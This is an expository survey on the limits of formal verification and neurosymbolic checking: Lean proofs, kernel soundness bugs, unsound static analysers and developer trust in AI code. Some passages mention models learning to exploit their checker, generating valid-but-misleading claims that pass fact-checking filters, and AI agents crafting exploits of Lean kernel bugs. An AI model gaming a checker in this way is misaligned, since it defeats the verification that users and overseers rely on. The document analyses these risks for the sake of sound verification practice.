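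Training can make translation more reliable. Ganguly and colleagues collected examples in which a model reached the right answer using a formal problem that was consistent and based on the text. They trained other models on these examples and tested them on 37 benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 85.6% to 97.0% accuracy per attempt, and the share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 99.5% per attempt. These are measured error rates, as in statistical learning, and they limit how far a user can trust the solver's proofs.

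*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that checks the translation as well as the reasoning. A language model proposes facts and rules from the text, a gate admits only those that the source appears to support, and a solver derives the answer. The system reads each question twice and abstains if the two readings lead to different answers.

The system also limits what the model may propose. In a dispute over rent, for instance, the model might be allowed to write "the March rent was unpaid" but not "the tenant is in breach", which has to be derived using a rule. This prevents the model from stating the conclusion as a premise, although it can still get the basic facts wrong.

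Li and colleagues prove that every answer the system gives follows from premises with recorded support in the source. The proof assumes that two programs are sound, the one that verifies the reasoning and the one that compares the premises with the source. Programmers can meet the first assumption with ordinary logic, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the second for everyday text. In their test on contracts, a language model compared the premises with the source, and it may misread a clause in the same way as the model that proposed the premise.

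The experiments show how much that assumption matters. On 240 legal questions designed to require two to four steps of reasoning, a language model alone was right 84.6% of the time, and a single reading plus the solver 98.8%. The full system answered 233 of the questions, all correctly. By the rule of three, its error rate on such questions is probably below 1.3%.

On ContractNLI, a public test of whether a contract supports a given statement, the system was much less reliable. With DeepSeek as the language model, it answered 79.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of its answers were wrong. Checking the premises against the source had removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both readings agreed, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, the same check removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

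A majority vote over many readings removes the model's occasional slips but not the errors it makes consistently. If 5% of questions mislead the model in the same way almost every time, the vote will still be wrong on about 5% of questions.

### Valid conclusions that mislead

Some fact-checking systems approve a claim if it follows from verified facts. Even with a perfect translation, a claim that passes this test can leave a reader with a false belief, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a position paper for the ICLR 2026 conference.

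Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The following claims are both logically valid consequences of it:

- "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." A statement of the form "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But most readers will infer that other countries may face higher tariffs, which nothing in the record supports.
- "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is true. But readers will infer that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

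Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a claim. A logic program would then check each inference, and the claim's score would be the share that passed. If the model listed four inferences and three followed from the verified facts, the claim would score 75%.

The paper reports no experiments with this method, and its own examples suggest that the method would penalize some harmless claims. People reasonably infer from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that it is also possible that it won't. That does not follow in standard logic, so the method would lower the claim's score. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to rival proposals that add a further test to logical soundness, but it also applies to their own method.

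They also consider the objection that people who spread misinformation prefer simple lies to clever conditionals. They reply that an automated system could learn to write technically valid claims because those get past the filter. As in the earlier problem, the model learns to exploit its checker, but here the checker applies its rule without error. The fault is in the specification, which requires a claim to follow from the facts but not to leave readers with a true impression.

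The argument hardly applies to checking plans or proofs, because their specifications do not depend on what a reader will infer. It matters more for fact-checking, where nobody has a formal definition of "misleading". Using a language model to list the likely inferences would put a learned component inside the checker, so developers would have to measure how many misleading claims the checker let through.

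## What can still be wrong after a proof has been checked?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, every step follows from the axioms, provided that the assistant works correctly. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much such a check is worth. In program verification, researchers write a formal specification of a program and prove that the program meets it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this was "bound to fail".

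De Millo and colleagues begin with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to others, who look for mistakes, restate the proof in their own terms and use the result in other work. This process is slow and imperfect, but it does correct errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues saw no equivalent process for programs, because the verification of even a small program could fill dozens of pages that nobody would want to read.

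They also pointed out that customers describe what they want informally, so somebody has to turn the description into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. They warned of a "Titanic effect", in which engineers who are sure that a program cannot fail leave out the safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no provision for run-time errors because they expected none.

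### Replies to the early critics

The journal printed readers' letters under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI, compared an unverified program to a conjecture. He likened programmers who only ran tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, answered the complaint that nobody would read the proofs by noting that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler. He hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

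Maurer conceded that one can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. A verified billing program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not rule that out. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, thought this problem was fatal to verification. He argued that a formal specification would be about as long as the program and just as prone to mistakes, so a verifier could show only that two pieces of code agreed. De Millo and colleagues replied to the letters that no objective evidence showed verification to be as effective as ordinary testing. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport said their paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions.

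The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988), where he argued that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. In his view, one can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience.

Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised one when he wrote that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

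In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise agreed with Fetzer that a proof is about a mathematical model of a computer, and called it a fallacy to treat the model as the machine. But every use of mathematics in engineering depends on a model, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines and know how they work. Fetzer's argument is therefore a good reason to reject Hoare's claim, but not to give up verification.

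McCarthy drafted a reply too. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) listed the ways in which a verified program could still fail:

- The machine may break down.
- The manual may describe the machine wrongly.
- The compiler may contain a mistake.
- The program that checks the proof may contain a mistake.
- The specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

One of his examples is a program that directs aircraft at an airport. The program's text may be enough to prove that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Proving that planes land safely also requires assumptions about sensors, radios and pilots. He defended the advice taker in a similar way in 1958, calling the logic faultless but not guaranteeing the premises. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes a similar view in *The philosophical problem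 of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), where he writes that each such assumption has to be dealt with somehow, though not necessarily by a proof.

De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for any real program. They were wrong about what was feasible. In 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. But De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such proofs, so confidence in the result has to come from something other than reading the proof.

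### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what to ask before concluding that such a paper is correct. The first question is whether the statement in the Lean code matches the theorem in the paper.

The post's two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of a mismatch. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

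Anyone who tried to write a proof would soon notice that mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify. The statement would then have a very short proof and nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

Reading the statement can take much longer than this. Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, lacks many advanced definitions, so authors have to write their own. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them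 all carefully.

The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that this statement is right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would usually be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. However, some mistakes would leave the statement provable. For example, if one entry were so broad that it covered every group, the statement would be trivially true.

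Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem would have been wrong for about one result in eight.

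The next check is whether the code compiles, which was hard to find out for the Fermat proof. The post's author ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds two more checks. The file with the main proof has to be among those that Lean compiles. The proof should also rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, because Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, and mark a step as unproved and carry on.

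A prank shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny Lean file that appears to prove the theorem. The security company had found a text-handling function whose compiled version could give a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. This mismatch makes it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof's list of axioms contained an extra entry, which requires the user to trust the compiler too. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the rest of the mismatch within five days.

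### Does the written proof match the checked one?

Even when the statement is right, the proof that Lean checked may differ from the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem and does not claim that the written proof is wrong, but it argues that Lean did not check the written proof.

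In one example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The user asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the user's argument is still wrong.

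In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the derivatives of a solution, up to order m, by the derivatives of a given function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires derivatives up to order m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean code. Both sums converge, because any exponent above 2 is enough in two dimensions, so the paper's stronger bound looks right too. But a person has to confirm that bound, because the Lean proof doesn't cover it. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to bound the same quantity, and the resulting expressions are hard to compare.

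These discrepancies matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas or learn why the theorem holds, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes results that Lean has verified but regards that belief as an appeal to authority, and argues that a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for working through an argument sceptically oneself. De Millo and colleagues valued proofs for a similar reason.

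Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do. But this theoretical result is about every possible text, and it gives no estimate of how often translations go wrong in practice. Maurer answered a similar argument in 1979 by pointing out that we can prove that particular programs halt, even though we can't do so for every program that halts. Likewise, a mathematician can compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

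### Is the checker itself correct?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a file, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any claim follows from a contradiction, as with the inconsistent premises about Ann's lease.

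skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix one hour later. The mistake was in the kernel's code and not in Lean's logical theory. A mathematician was unlikely to trigger it by accident, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary input would have caught the faulty term. The file had to bypass that part and send its definition directly to the kernel.

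AI systems can now deliberately look for bugs that make a verifier overconfident about its own correctness. McCarthy had thought such bugs unlikely, which is reasonable for accidents. Lean's developers fixed at least four soundness bugs in its kernel in July and August 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another, found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two exploits for it.

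Users can guard against bugs in one kernel by checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel. Lean can export proofs in a basic form that other programs can read. The main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Comparator, a tool described in Lean's package registry, takes the statement and the proof from separate files and checks that the proof establishes the intended statement using only permitted axioms. It can also run nanoda. According to Lean's later release notes, some of the 2026 bugs affected Comparator unless its users also ran an outside checker.

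A false proof would rarely get past two kernels with unrelated faults if nobody was looking for those faults. This is less reassuring when someone is looking, as Lean's release note of July 28, 2026 explains. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through a second, unrelated bug. The file's author can use the part of a proof that one kernel ignores to exploit a weakness in the other. Details of the August bugs come from Lean's release note of August 21, 2026.

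| Fault | What nanoda did |
|---|---|
| Missing check that let the Collatz file through | Did not have this fault, but an outdated version accepted the file because of another |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof too |
| Memory error in the software that Lean's kernel runs on | Was not affected |

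A second kernel also helps less if it copies the first. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the fault behind the Collatz file because its authors had adapted that part from the official kernel. The developers believe lean4lean did not share the fault in the third row, so running all three checkers would probably have exposed that false proof. The Lean organisation has said it will invest in more independent checkers.

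### What did testing find in a verified program?

lean-zip is a program for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte. If the program compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original. A program that merely copied its input would also satisfy this theorem, so a useful specification needs more. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the standard compression format.

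*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes using a Claude agent to attack the program. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs to look for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in older compression software.

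The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. Without knowing about the proofs, it described the program as one of the most memory-safe it had analysed. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that opens archives could crash because it did not check a size stated in the file against the file's real length. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory, could reserve too little space and then write past the end of it. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

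Both bugs fit McCarthy's list. The crash came from a missing specification, while the runtime bug was in software that every proof about a running Lean program assumes is correct. kirancodes compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. In both cases, testing supported the existing proofs, which is some of the evidence that De Millo and colleagues asked for in 1979.

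The tests alone would have justified a much weaker claim. If every run had been an independent random draw that reached the verified code, the rule of three would bound the rate of memory errors on similar inputs at about one in 35 million. The round-trip theorem covers every input below the size limit, including any an attacker might choose, but it applies only to the parts of the program it describes, and only if the runtime works.

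### How do these risks compare with an error rate?

After a kernel has checked a proof, the remaining risk lies in the statement, the kernel, and the software and hardware underneath. Making the proof longer adds very little risk, because the kernel checks every line by the same rules. Without a checker, mistakes accumulate. If a model gets 1% of its answers wrong, a user who asks twice as many questions can expect twice as many mistakes. If a model had written the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof without a checker, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of error on each line, the chance of a flawless proof would be about two in a million.

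A fault in a proof checker's kernel may affect many proofs, but once somebody finds it, the developers can fix it for everyone. Users can then recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel to see which ones still pass. Developers can't remove a model's 1% error rate this way, because its mistakes usually have no single cause.

However, nobody can measure the remaining risk as an error rate. Even if Lean had checked millions of ordinary proofs without trouble, that would not have shown how it would treat Kumar's file, which was designed to exploit a fault. In the earlier formula for an imperfect checker, f is the share of wrong proposals that the checker accepts. Even before the repairs, f was close to zero for mathematicians' honest mistakes, but it could be close to 100% for proofs built around the fault by someone who knew about it.

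Rewarding a model for every proof Lean accepts can also raise f, so developers who train models this way have even more reason than mathematicians to run a second kernel and keep both kernels up to date.

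## When do practitioners do without soundness, and what do they get in return?

Few programmers prove that their programs are correct, but many use a static analyser, which looks for errors in code without running it. Such a tool could in principle guarantee that a program contains no errors of a given kind, but the people who build and buy static analysers have mostly chosen to do without that guarantee.

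### The price of missing nothing

A verifier reports that a program has no errors of a certain kind, and it is sound only if it misses none. A bug finder reports that a particular line contains an error, so by the general definition of soundness it must raise no false alarms. Peter O'Hearn published a logic for this kind of bug finding in 2019. Most writers, however, apply the verifier's meaning to every tool. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines a sound bug detector as one that can detect all possible errors of some class. Such a tool may raise any number of false alarms, and it usually raises many.

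For example, a program might set y to 1 if n is positive and to 0 otherwise, then later divide by y only if n is positive. The division is always safe, but an analyser that records only that y may be 0 or 1 can't rule out a division by zero, so if it is sound, it has to warn. A more precise analyser could connect the two tests of n and drop the warning, but it would need more computation. For most interesting properties, however, no analyser can get every program right, so a sound one will always raise false alarms on some programs.

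Xie and colleagues therefore weigh the errors a tool misses, the computing power it needs, and the time its users spend on it. Suppose a program contains 100 errors and a user needs ten minutes to examine each report. A sound tool reports all 100 errors along with 900 false alarms, which take about 167 hours to examine in total. An unsound tool reports 60 errors and 15 false alarms, which take 12.5 hours. The sound tool finds 40 more errors in about 154 more hours, or nearly four hours per additional error. That time is well spent if one of those errors could bring down an aircraft, but hard to justify if most of them would cause only minor annoyance.

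### Why Coverity's makers gave up soundness

Users won't read a thousand reports when 900 of them are wrong, although the calculation assumes they will. Coverity learned this after it started selling a university research group's bug finder in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) describes its developers' experience. By then, about 700 customers had licensed the tool for more than a billion lines of code.

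Coverity's tool looked for code that broke rules, for example by taking a lock and never releasing it. The developers wanted it to find as many serious errors as possible in millions of lines of code, with few false alarms and little work for the customer. Giving up soundness let them handle the easiest cases first. They could ignore any construct that caused many false alarms, and skip whole functions or files if necessary.

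Coverity's sales depended on a trial. An engineer ran the tool on a customer's code, which nobody at the company had seen before, and presented the results a few hours later, with no time to remove mistakes. If the first three or so reports were false alarms, people tended to dismiss the tool.

In the developers' experience, a false-alarm rate above 30% easily caused problems. Users ignored the reports and overlooked the real errors among them. As their trust fell, they started to label complicated real errors as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks, and the developers usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more errors. The sound tool in the example has a false-alarm rate of 90%, so its users might fix fewer errors than users of the unsound one.

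Users also rejected reports that they didn't understand. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Coverity therefore abandoned analyses whose results were hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. It could find them without too much difficulty, but many customers could not follow the explanations.

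Some customers who were shown a serious memory error in important code understood it but didn't care, answering that the program would crash and they would get a call. Companies with more than about 1,000 reports usually left the existing errors alone and fixed only new ones. Coverity's developers thought this was more rational than it seems, because changing old code can break it. At one company, programmers had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a better version of the tool reported 3,600, which made their manager furious. Coverity tried to keep the change in its reports below 5% per release, so it had to leave out some techniques that might have found more errors.

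Coverity's customers rarely complained about errors its tool missed, since they usually had no way to know about them. A fault in the early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Customers did notice when the tool missed an error they had planted as a test or one that had recently hurt them. So Coverity's sales show that an unsound tool can be worth buying, but they are poor evidence that the errors it missed were harmless.

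### Soundiness and its attackers

Unsound analysis was controversial among researchers around 2000. By 2015 it was normal. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no sound whole-program analyser that could handle industrial programs in a mainstream language.

One obstacle is eval, a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. If the text comes from outside the program, a sound analyser must assume that it could do anything, including change almost any value the program uses, and can then prove very little about the rest of the program. So analysers often assume that eval does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. Analysers for Java commonly ignore reflection, which lets a running program choose which code to call, and analysers for C and C++ ignore some effects of arithmetic on memory addresses.

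Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it treats most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few features that experts know are hard to analyse. Those features can be common. Few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, and an analyser that ignores reflection may miss most of a large Java program. A tool that is sound except for eval therefore gives little assurance about a program that relies on eval. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to state which features a tool ignores and to measure the effect on real programs.

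They also list security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This is questionable, because an attacker can look for the cases that a tool ignores. If an app store screens for password theft with an analyser that ignores eval, a thief can put the password-stealing code inside eval. This is true however rarely honest apps use eval for anything harmful, just as Lean's record with ordinary proofs was no guide to a file that someone had written to exploit its kernel.

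The objection is weaker when a company analyses its own code for honest mistakes. If the code contains 20 exploitable flaws and an unsound tool finds 15, fixing those leaves attackers only five to discover. But they need only one, and the company can't infer from a clean report that none are left.

### How much did one unsound analyser miss?

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, measured how often an analyser's unsound assumptions fail in practice. They studied Clousot, a widely used commercial analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform. Clousot makes several simplifying assumptions to save time and avoid false alarms:

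- It treats whole numbers as unlimited. In C#, a .NET language, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 normally gives −2,147,483,648, because the result no longer fits in the space for an ordinary integer.
- It assumes that two arrays are separate unless the code explicitly makes them the same. If they are in fact one array under two names, changing one also changes the other.
- It ignores the blocks of code that a program runs to recover from an error.

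The researchers wrote a program that inserts a check wherever Clousot relies on such an assumption. They applied it to 978 methods (named units of code) from six open-source projects and then ran the projects' own tests. Clousot had made none of these assumptions in 326 methods, or 33%, so they counted its analysis of those as sound. Many of those methods were only a few instructions long. The tests ran 396 of the others, and at least one assumption failed in 55 of them. The failure rate ranged from 2% to 26% across the projects.

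Christakis and colleagues then examined all 70 places where an assumption had failed. They considered every path through each method and every possible input, and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result. In a password-hashing library, for example, 31% of the arithmetic operations they checked overflowed, but the library's code apparently relied on the overflow. Other failures were harmless because the program never used the affected value again.

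Several of the 70 failures came from the same methods, so we cannot treat them as a random sample and use the rule of three to put the share that hide an error below about 4%. All the projects' tests had passed, so their developers had already fixed any errors those tests revealed, and Christakis and colleagues accept that this partly explains the result. They did not track Clousot's assumptions about concurrency or reflection, and could not detect assumptions that fail only in situations the tests never created.

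The study therefore suggests that Clousot's unsoundness did little harm in six ordinary projects. The researchers had no sound version of Clousot to compare it with, so they could not measure whether unsoundness reduced false alarms or running time. The study also provides no evidence about hostile code, because none of the projects was written to deceive an analyser.

### Type systems that are unsound by design

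Many programmers rely on a type system, a simpler kind of analysis. It gives each value a type, such as "number" or "text", and rejects operations that don't suit that type. A type system is sound if a program that passes its checks never treats a value as the wrong type.

C's type system is unsound because a programmer can tell the compiler to treat an ordinary number as a memory address, and the compiler will not check what is stored there. According to Xie and colleagues, the type systems of C and C++ were deliberately unsound because a completely sound one seemed likely to make programs slow and the languages awkward to use.

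Microsoft's TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is a more recent case. Its published design goals explicitly exclude a provably correct type system, in favour of a balance between correctness and productivity. For example, TypeScript allows a program to treat a list of dogs as a list of animals. The program can then add a cat to that list, and crash when it calls the "bark" method on every item, because the cat has no such method. A sound checker could prevent this by not allowing a list of dogs to be used as a list of animals, but it would also reject harmless programs that only read the list. Livshits and colleagues consider TypeScript very useful for large projects despite its unsoundness.

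A type error typically makes a TypeScript program stop with an error message or carry on with a wrong value. In a C program, it may overwrite unrelated data in memory, and attackers have long used such errors to take control of computers.

Xie and colleagues predicted that in almost every area, widely used unsound tools would appear before sound ones, because a sound design is harder to make fast and convenient. Type systems fit this pattern. By their account, Java, released in the mid-1990s, was the first widely used language whose static type system was meant to be sound. In 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate showed that it had been unsound since a revision in 2004. Hardly anyone had noticed, and Java limits the harm by also checking types while a program runs. Google deliberately gave its language Dart unsound types at first, but made them sound in 2018, partly because a compiler can produce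 faster code when it can rely on the types.

Many programmers accept even weaker checking. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of respondents used JavaScript and 58% used Python. Neither language checks types before a program runs unless the programmer adds a separate tool. People choose languages for many reasons, and JavaScript is built into web browsers, so these figures don't prove that programmers dislike types.

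### How developers use AI code that they distrust

AI coding tools offer no guarantee of correctness, and many developers use them despite doubting their accuracy. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools in development or planned to, but only 33% trusted the tools' accuracy, while 46% distrusted it. About 65% used the tools at least weekly, so at least three in ten respondents used them every week without trusting their accuracy.

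About 66% of respondents had received answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. About 76% had no plans to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, compared with 29% for writing code.

In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked when people trust AI output instead of how much they trust its accuracy. The answers were as follows.

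| View of output from AI tools | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in one year. Most of that rise may come from the new wording. A developer who trusts only easily verified output fits the first answer in 2026, but might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The share with favourable attitudes towards AI tools, based on similar wording in both years, rose only from 60% to 62%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that respondents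 choose to take part and are not a random sample of developers.

The 2026 answers suggest that many developers use AI for proposals that they then check themselves. Their choice of tasks fits this, since they mainly used AI to generate code in areas they knew well (67%) and to debug (61%), and much less to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems (20%). Mistakes are easier to spot in familiar code, and easier to undo on a developer's own machine than in production.

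How much this protects them depends on how often they check. Suppose 80% of an AI tool's changes are right, and a developer who examines a change catches nine out of ten wrong ones. By the earlier formula for an imperfect checker, about 98% of the changes the developer accepts are right. If the developer examines only half of the changes and accepts the rest unread, the figure falls to 88%.

Sonar (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers and reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, while only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project's shared record. At least 48% of the developers therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. This gap is partly due to how the questions were worded, since a careful developer might not fully trust any code, and someone who skips the check on a one-line change doesn't "always" verify. Sonar also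 sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in showing that developers need help with checking.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put the use of AI agents at 59% in spring 2026, almost twice the 2025 figure. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked more detailed questions of 203 people who use coding agents, which write code and also take actions such as running a command or reading a file. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

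Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. An action can do harm that never shows up in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because the developers who were aware may simply use agents more.

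These are still developers' accounts of their own habits, and research that Wu and colleagues review gives reasons to doubt such accounts. In one experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In another, experienced open-source developers thought AI had sped them up, but they had taken 19% longer. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes accepted unfamiliar code because it passed its tests. Much of this research involved weaker tools than those of late 2026, so the 19% figure may no longer hold. Developers can still be wrong about how well a change has been checked.

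Records of actual use are better evidence of behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when they saw a problem.

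### Do practitioners not want guarantees, or can they not afford them?

No well-known survey appears to have asked machine-learning practitioners directly what they would give up for a formal guarantee, though a less prominent one may exist. The closest studies cover related questions. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) asked people who build AI products how they prevent problems, for example by balancing the training data or choosing a particular algorithm. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) asked how practitioners monitor their systems, which is a way of catching errors after they happen. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 30 people from 17 institutions, mostly about industrial projects. All of them already used formal verification, so the interviews can't explain why other practitioners chose not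 to use it.

Practitioners who do without a soundness guarantee may still want one. Without direct answers, one has to infer their motives from their choices, and a choice reveals little about preferences if the alternative was not available. Coverity's customers could not have bought a sound tool that handled 20 million lines of C overnight, because nobody sold one. Most people who use large neural networks likewise cannot get a soundness guarantee. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, notes that worst-case guarantees are generally difficult to obtain. Verification tools scale poorly to large systems, and a guarantee requires assumptions about the system's surroundings.

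Some evidence does suggest that practitioners are indifferent to soundness. The Coverity customers who dismissed a memory error had already been shown it and needed only to fix the code, so a guarantee that no such errors remained would have been worth little to them. Web developers could also choose Facebook's Flow, a type checker released in 2014 that was generally designed to favor soundness, accepting false alarms to avoid missing errors. TypeScript became far more popular, although its better support in code editors may explain much of that.

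Other evidence suggests that practitioners do without soundness because of the burden it adds. Programmers accepted Java's and Dart's stricter types when those came with a usable language, and Google adopted soundness in Dart partly because it made programs faster. Xie and colleagues had predicted that people would use sound analyses where soundness adds little burden, and where a single missed error could be catastrophic. They expected most sound tools to need some help from the programmer, such as a note stating what a function may assume about its inputs, because a little extra information can turn an impossible analysis into a fast one. Few programmers like writing such notes, but AI systems can now write both notes and proofs, which leaves programmers with less work.

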